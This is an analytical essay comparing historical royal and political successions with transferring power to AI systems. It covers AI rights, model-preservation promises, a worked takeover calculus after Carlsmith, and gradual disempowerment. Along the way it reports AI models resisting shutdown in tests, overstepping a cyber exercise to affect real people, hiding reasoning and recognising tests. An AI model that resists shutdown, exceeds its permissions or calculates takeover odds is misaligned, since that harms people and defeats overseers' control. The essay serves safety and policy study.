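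Even when trade is worth more than war, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help with this problem too, by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

The historical mechanism is to give a dangerous party something to lose, like the privileges of European lords or of the general in McMahon and Slantchev's model. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that trade can change attitudes, but voting for peace is easier than choosing not to fight a war one expects to win.

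Trade keeps the peace only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs become better at every task. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines. But the argument fails if the AI lacks energy, because people need energy to live. The AI would then do better to seize the power supply and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark".

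The most serious objection is that rights would let AIs grow rich and powerful until they no longer needed human cooperation. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI of moderate power would attack at once if it had no rights, so rights could at worst delay the conflict. They concede that a delayed war could be worse, because humans might have won the earlier one. Their reply also depends on the claim that war is nearly certain without such rights. They acknowledge that other game-theoretic models could describe the situation, and in some of those, peace is possible without new rights.

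To limit the danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and could require them to disclose how they use computing power. Fines would deter an AI only if it had property to lose. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy or improve themselves, or to keep their activities private.

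The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that no legal system should make AIs legal persons at present, because companies could hide behind them. If a self-driving car were a person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay for the harm it caused, even if the car owned nothing and so could not pay. Salib and Goldstein's AIs would own property and could pay, but a company could still set up an AI with very little. Chesterman would rather strengthen the duties of the people behind AI systems. This would help the victims of today's accidents more than it would address Salib and Goldstein's concern, an AI that nobody can control.

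*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and of the computing power they need to exist. It treats people's ability to switch AIs off as the main reason an AI would try to take over. If that is wrong, people would lose the ability to switch AIs off without the expected reduction in takeover risk. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) also suggests that a stable legal status could encourage advanced AIs to cooperate, but it would let people take them offline temporarily, since this need not do them lasting harm.

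### Promises to retired models

Political exit guarantees make leaving office less frightening, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made similar promises to its models. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, safety was a key reason, because some Claude models had tried to avoid shutdown during tests.

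Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. It was the first model to go through the company's whole deprecation process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic kept the model available as an exception, partly because it was popular, and gave it a blog. The Decoder reports that the company has not promised to do the same for future models or to act on every preference a model expresses.

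One objection to preservation is that a stored model does nothing. Preservation might reassure a model that only wanted to survive. But a model that resisted retirement because it wanted to finish a task, or because it disapproved of its replacement, would gain almost nothing from having its weights stored. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, the promise makes exit safe but not very valuable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praises the commitments as going beyond anything he has seen at other AI companies, but says much more remains to be done, especially to keep old models accessible.

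Anthropic can answer that preserving a model is cheap and keeps the option of running it again. The low cost also makes the promise more believable, because Anthropic would gain very little by deleting old files, whereas Tokayev gained power by abolishing Nazarbayev's privileges. Still, no outsider can enforce the commitment, and it ends if the company shuts down.

### Widening authority in stages

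Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave and why. It says that Anthropic expects to let AIs take more kinds of action on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour grows. It describes giving AIs irrevocable power over important matters as a much bigger step that calls for extreme caution, and says the company wants to avoid this for now wherever possible. In the meantime, Claude may disagree openly and decline to help with things it thinks are wrong, but it should not undermine legitimate human oversight.

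Rulers have long tested heirs and protégés by giving them a province or a ministry to run while keeping the power to dismiss them. This method has the same weakness as a patron's choice of a loyal successor, because obedience under supervision reveals little about how a successor will act once supervision ends.

AI developers have some advantages over a patron. They can test copies of a model in thousands of invented situations, including some where it appears to have escaped supervision, and they can partly examine its internal workings. It is uncertain whether such tests reveal a model's motives or whether training shapes them.

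Power can also become irrevocable without anyone deciding to make it so. Mugabe had the legal right to dismiss Mnangagwa in 2017, but the army's support for Mnangagwa had made that right useless. A company might likewise keep the right to withdraw an AI's authority after losing the staff who could do the work instead. It could guard against this by checking regularly that withdrawal is still possible, for instance by suspending the system and having people take over its work for a while. This would be expensive, and a company in close competition with others would be tempted to skip it.

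### A rule that humans always keep control

The UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to rule out a succession. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

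Mexico's ban on second presidential terms was so simple that Miguel Alemán's opponents in his party knew what to unite against when he considered breaking it. A rule that humans keep control of AI systems could also help people unite against a violation, if they could agree on when someone had broken it.

That is hard to do, as Kokotajlo's child king shows. A minister could sign every order that an AI drafted, and humans would formally still be in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines people as being in control if they can set achievable goals and reliably reach them. To do this, they must be able to change their goals, notice what is happening and respond to it, have enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and rely on subordinates whose goals are close enough to their own. Under this definition, a minister who signs everything is not in control,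 because he no longer sets the goals.

Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. A compact could therefore let AIs run an electricity grid while people alone make decisions about war, elections and the design of new AIs. But it would not cover every danger they describe, because AI could disrupt human institutions so badly that people lost control without any AI gaining it.

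The compact would also be hard to enforce. Each government would worry that its rivals were secretly letting AIs make faster and better military decisions, and no court could compel any of them to stop. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States and China, which cannot trust each other to keep an agreement, might trust suitably designed AIs to enforce one. But AIs powerful enough to enforce an agreement on both countries would also be powerful enough to betray them, so governments that used AIs to enforce the compact would have to trust those AIs in order to keep control.

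## Where the comparison with AI systems fails

The proposals for AI rights, preserved models and staged authority are based on arrangements that restrained human successors. Those arrangements worked in a world where rulers died, rebels often lost, outsiders could intervene and the winner still needed subjects. AI systems may not face the same conditions, but their developers have powers over them that no king had over his son.

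### Waiting for a ruler who does not die

In Zhou's model, an heir has a reason to wait because the ruler will die. Individual ministers and chief executives die too, but other people replace them, and humanity has no expected date of death. An AI system that waited for people to leave power naturally might wait forever.

The earlier example of the heir shows how much this matters. With power of 0.4, he gains 1 on average by rebelling. If the ruler dies while he is still heir, he has a 70% chance of taking the throne, which is worth 0.7 × 15 − 5 = 5.5 to him, and he discounts the future by 10% per period. Suppose that the ruler never strips him of his title and dies with probability d in each period. The value of waiting, V, is then

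V = 0.9 × [5.5d + (1 − d)V],

which gives V = 4.95d ÷ (0.1 + 0.9d).

| Chance that the ruler dies in each period | Value of waiting | Value of rebelling now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.95 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.61 | 1 |
| 5% | 1.71 | 1 |
| 2% | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

When the ruler's chance of dying falls below about 2.5% per period, the heir does better by rebelling than by waiting, even though he will probably lose and the ruler has never threatened him. If the ruler will never die, the heir gains nothing by waiting. Stronger legal protection for his claim would not help, because it takes effect only when the ruler dies.

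An AI could be more patient than a prince, since it does not age. An heir who discounted the future by 1% per period instead of 10% would wait as long as the ruler's chance of dying was at least about 0.2%. But if that chance were zero, he would not wait, however patient he was.

Zhou also assumes that the heir gets nothing while he waits, which need not be true of an AI. If the heir received 0.1 in every period, the total would be worth 1, as much as the rebellion. Modest benefits might keep a fairly weak successor loyal. He would need much more, 0.64 per period, if there were a 10% chance in each period that the ruler would strip him of his title, a loss of 5. Developers often replace their models, but a model that did not mind being replaced would lose nothing by it.

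A weak successor may also keep the peace only because he expects to grow stronger. Suppose the heir expects his power to rise from 0.4 to 0.6 in the next period. Rebelling then would be worth 4, or 3.6 after discounting, which is more than he would gain by rebelling now. He therefore waits, and in the meantime he behaves just as a loyal heir would.

People could replace the ruler's death with a fixed date for handing over some authority, as Mexico did with its presidential terms. That would give an AI something to wait for, but the commitment problem would return because people could postpone the date, whereas no king could postpone his own death for long.

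### When a rebel is almost sure to win

Rebels have usually taken a serious risk. About half of the coup attempts against modern dictators failed, and plotters who failed could expect prison or death.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what changes when that risk disappears. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) begins with the conditions under which an AI could rationally choose a takeover. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and a takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and be useful. For example, an AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that would take a month to complete.

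An AI that meets these conditions compares its best takeover plan with its best harmless alternative. Carlsmith lists five factors in the comparison:

- Non-takeover satisfaction is the value the AI places on the harmless alternative.
- Ambition is the value it places on the world it would control after a successful takeover.
- Inhibition is its dislike of what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.
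- Success probability is its own estimate of its chances.
- Failed-takeover aversion is its dislike of the outcome if it tries and fails.

Carlsmith gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how the factors interact. Suppose the harmless alternative is worth 9 to the AI, a successful takeover is worth 10 minus 0.5 for the steps along the way, and a failed attempt is worth −20. With success probability p, an attempt is worth 9.5p − 20(1 − p) on average. That is −5.25 at even odds and 6.55 at 90%, both below 9, so the AI prefers the harmless alternative. It prefers to attempt a takeover only when p is above about 98%. If it valued a successful takeover at 30 instead of 10, that threshold would fall to about 59%.

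So an AI with modest aims could be safe at the odds most human rebels faced but dangerous if it were nearly certain to win. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI risk depend heavily on this near-certainty of winning. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI that only has to make one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. This makes sense only if taking over involves almost no effort or risk for the AI.

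An AI with many easy routes to power could also get around its inhibitions. If its inhibitions took 2 off the value of every route in the example, it would never attack, because even certain success would be worth only 8. But with enough routes, it might find one they don't cover.

Even an AI that was almost certain to succeed might not try to take over a country. If it could do so only by destroying the country, it might gain less than it would from a harmless alternative. If it needed allies with other goals, it would have to share the gains with them. It might also value something that a takeover would interrupt.

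In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI could take over on its own if progress were extremely fast. But by the time it arrived, somewhat weaker AIs would already have strengthened computer security, and some would be watching it.

Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft difficult. Rulers relied heavily on option control, because even a rival who hated the king might not rebel if he feared losing. If AIs became almost certain to win, preventing them from seizing power would depend almost entirely on their motives.

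### Who could enforce a bargain

Outsiders settled or influenced many historical transfers. A Delaware court could rule on who held a board seat, the Catholic Church decided which royal sons were legitimate, and Russian-led troops supported Tokayev in 2022.

A state can play this role in a dispute over one AI system today, because it can force a company to shut the system down. In a conflict between people and AIs in general, every human court would belong to one side. An AI would have reason to doubt that a human judge would enforce a promise against humanity's interests, and people would have similar doubts about an AI judge.

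Other AIs might check a dangerous one, much as modern rulers use militarised police to counterbalance their armies. Carlsmith considers this a weak protection to depend on, because the AIs could join forces or each stop obeying people independently. De Bruin's finding that rival forces make coups less likely to succeed may not apply to AIs. A presidential guard and an army have different commanders and careers, while AIs from one developer may have much the same training.

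Independent human evaluators can at least tell the public whether developers have their systems under control. The best known is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that evidence had been redacted. That is more than a court historian could usually do, but such an evaluator depends on the company for access and cannot compel it to change anything.

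If no one could enforce it, a bargain between people and AIs would last only while each side could still help or hurt the other, as South Africa's government and the ANC could.

### One heir and many copies

A king's heir was one person whose claim ended when he died, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a model, alter them, and use them to help build the model that replaces them.

Testing is much more informative for AI systems because they can be copied. Researchers can run the same model many times under known conditions and measure how often it acts in a certain way, which nobody could do with a prince. Historians still disagree about whether Lin Biao plotted against Mao, and they cannot rerun events to find out. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a cybersecurity exercise 43 times with the model Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given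 the model internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of those runs (21%) and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

A rebellion could also be easier to organise among copies of one model. A plotter at court has to approach colleagues who may betray him or prefer to wait, whereas copies might all reach the same decision without consulting one another. But copies with different instructions and information may behave differently, as the 43 runs did.

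A developer can also retrain a model it distrusts, whereas Mao could only remove his heirs. But a model that aimed to keep its current goals would have a reason to hide whatever the developer wanted to correct.

Finally, a model that helps build the next one is itself a creator with a successor. If it expected the new model to have different aims, it might try to delay the work or influence the result. Frequent replacement also complicates any bargain between people and AIs, who would have to agree on whether one version's promises bind the next.

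### Trained motives

Human successors had ambitions that nobody had designed, and even training the mamluks from boyhood did not remove theirs. AI developers influence a model's motives far more directly.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, by Tom Davidson, argues that AIs could be better than people because evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, while developers reward models for being helpful and honest and can watch them much more closely. An AI also seems less likely than a human dictator to want revenge. But people know far less about the values of future AIs than about human values, so the worst possibilities with AI may be worse. Davidson also expects future training to include many more tasks that a computer scores automatically, which would reward getting results more than kindness.

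Most AIs might be kinder than most people, but if an AI had seized power, its training would have failed in at least one important way. Davidson argues that this would be strong evidence that the AI was unwilling to accept human control, but weaker evidence that its other values were bad. People who seize power are probably also worse than average.

Some recent experiments support the view that developers can train good motives. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the training was about other people's choices. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved results on that test but not in separate audits. Teaching reasons apparently carried over to new situations better than drilling the right answers.

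Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, and the improvement extended to a benchmark the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, and a model that behaved well until it was strong enough to win would have a different kind of fault.

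Evidence on the other side suggests that an AI system's good behaviour in one context may not extend to others. Lindsey (2026), who leads work at Anthropic on understanding models' internal processes, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gap when it replayed its cybersecurity exercise. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often, although it frequently described such an attack as harmful when asked separately.

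*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) gives a mathematical account of how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that training on a wider variety of tasks with the same computing power favours strategies that work across all of them. Seeking reward is one such strategy, so variety alone may not produce the motives that developers want. This is a prediction from a model, whereas the results on Claude are observations, but it suggests a reason why training could go wrong even if every individual task looked harmless.

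Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers a way to examine motives that no king had. That advantage may be shrinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic's team is therefore working on methods to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

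The hardest thing to test is how an AI would behave if it really could take over. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls such situations "dangerous inputs". Developers can check that a model follows instructions when disobedience would do little harm, but they have to infer from this how it will behave when disobedience could succeed. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

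Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment in its models is very unlikely to have escaped notice, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on deliberate attempts to train bad ones. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

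If current models are safe only because they are weak, their good record is little evidence of how stronger ones would behave, which matters for the comparison with kings. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, takes a more favourable view of today's systems but reaches a similar position. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but that he remains very worried about future ones.

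### Losing power without a seizure

A change of dynasty usually left most people alive, and the new ruler needed them to farm, fight and pay taxes. It also happened at an identifiable time. People could lose power to AI systems that don't need their labor and might not leave most of them alive, and the loss could be too gradual to date.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen even if no AI ever plotted against anyone. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people both because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and people's spending of that money gives firms a reason to make what people want.

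If AIs did most of the work more cheaply, this dependence would weaken. Firms that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to firms that did not. Governments would collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so they would have less need to educate citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore taxpayers. Even dictators have needed soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated police force would remove that restraint.

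Attempts to protect people in one area could leave them exposed in another. If a government taxed AI profits and gave every citizen an income, people would keep their purchasing power. But the government would gain power over them, because they would depend on it for their income and it would no longer depend on their taxes.

In the milder version of this scenario, people grow richer but make a smaller share of decisions. In the extreme version, AIs outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. A start-up founder who grows richer as she loses control experiences something like the milder version, but courts protect what she owns, and she chose to sell.

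Judging transfers by whether they are peaceful is a problem in this scenario, because a gradual loss of influence would involve no coup and perhaps no deaths for a long time. It would look better than almost any royal succession, yet it might be permanent. It would also be hard to say who had lost power and when. Chin and colleagues point out that one group can keep control while another loses it, so the owners of AI companies might still feel secure after most citizens had lost influence.

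In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would accept this so passively. Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. People also act on their expectations. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to displace them might similarly start a serious conflict before it does.

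Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that companies and states would use their growing power to shape public opinion and that those who resisted AI would fall behind competitors who adopted it. This explains why resistance might fail, but not why people wouldn't resist at all. If Jedlička is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but people are not much safer, because resistance could lead to violence as well as to better rules.

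### Which differences help and which do harm

Some of the differences between AIs and human heirs should make a transfer safer, but each depends on a condition that may not last.

| Difference from human successions | Effect on the danger | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train the successor's motives | Lower | Training carries over to situations that nobody can test |
| Developers can test copies and inspect their reasoning | Lower | Models do not recognise tests or hide their reasoning |
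| Developers can retrain or withdraw a model | Lower | People are still strong and skilled enough to do so |
| Humanity does not die | Higher | AIs have no other good reason to wait |
| No outsider can enforce a bargain | Higher | AIs are too powerful for states to govern |
| Copies may act together without recruiting allies | Higher | The copies share the same aims |
| The winner does not need subjects | Higher | AIs and robots can do nearly all human work |

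Greater capability tends to weaken the safeguards in this table and increase the dangers. A more capable model is better at recognising a test, is harder to withdraw, and needs human workers less. The main exception is that capable AIs may help researchers improve training and monitoring, as Chen and colleagues' agents did for known faults. It is uncertain whether that help will arrive soon enough.

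### Using precedents for a case outside the sample

The strongest statistical objection to historical comparison is that some of the most important conditions never varied. Every ruler was mortal, every successor was human, and every regime needed people to work and fight for it. A study of 961 kings can compare eldest sons with brothers as successors, but it cannot estimate what would happen if kings lived forever. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about human labour, writing that "we have never seen its absence". Even oil states differ only slightly, since they still need soldiers and officials.

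Predictions from statistical models can also be far too confident in unusual cases, as Przeworski's was for the American election of 2020. AI systems differ from kings and presidents far more than that election differed from earlier ones. Writers also have so many precedents that they can choose the ones that suit their arguments, as Barnett does with aristocrats who prospered and Miller does with disasters.

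A mechanism found in historical precedents may apply to AI even where a measured rate does not. The finding that kings were safer under primogeniture gives no estimate for AI, but a commitment problem can arise whether or not both parties are human. The heir's calculation still applies if the ruler never dies, although the result is different. Precedents can also disprove sweeping claims, such as that a creator can always rely on a successor he has trained from childhood. Some mamluks were trained from childhood and still overthrew the rulers they served.

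The alternatives to historical analogy also have weaknesses. Abstract arguments about superintelligence depend on untested assumptions, and experiments on current models may not predict how stronger ones will behave. Jedlička treats historical analogies as "mainly heuristic", useful for noticing recurring patterns but not for predicting that AI will repeat them. This seems about right for the distant future but may be too cautious for the present. An AI system that can still be defeated, and still needs people to build its chips and run its power stations, is closer to a historical successor than a superintelligence would be.

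That period may be short. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.
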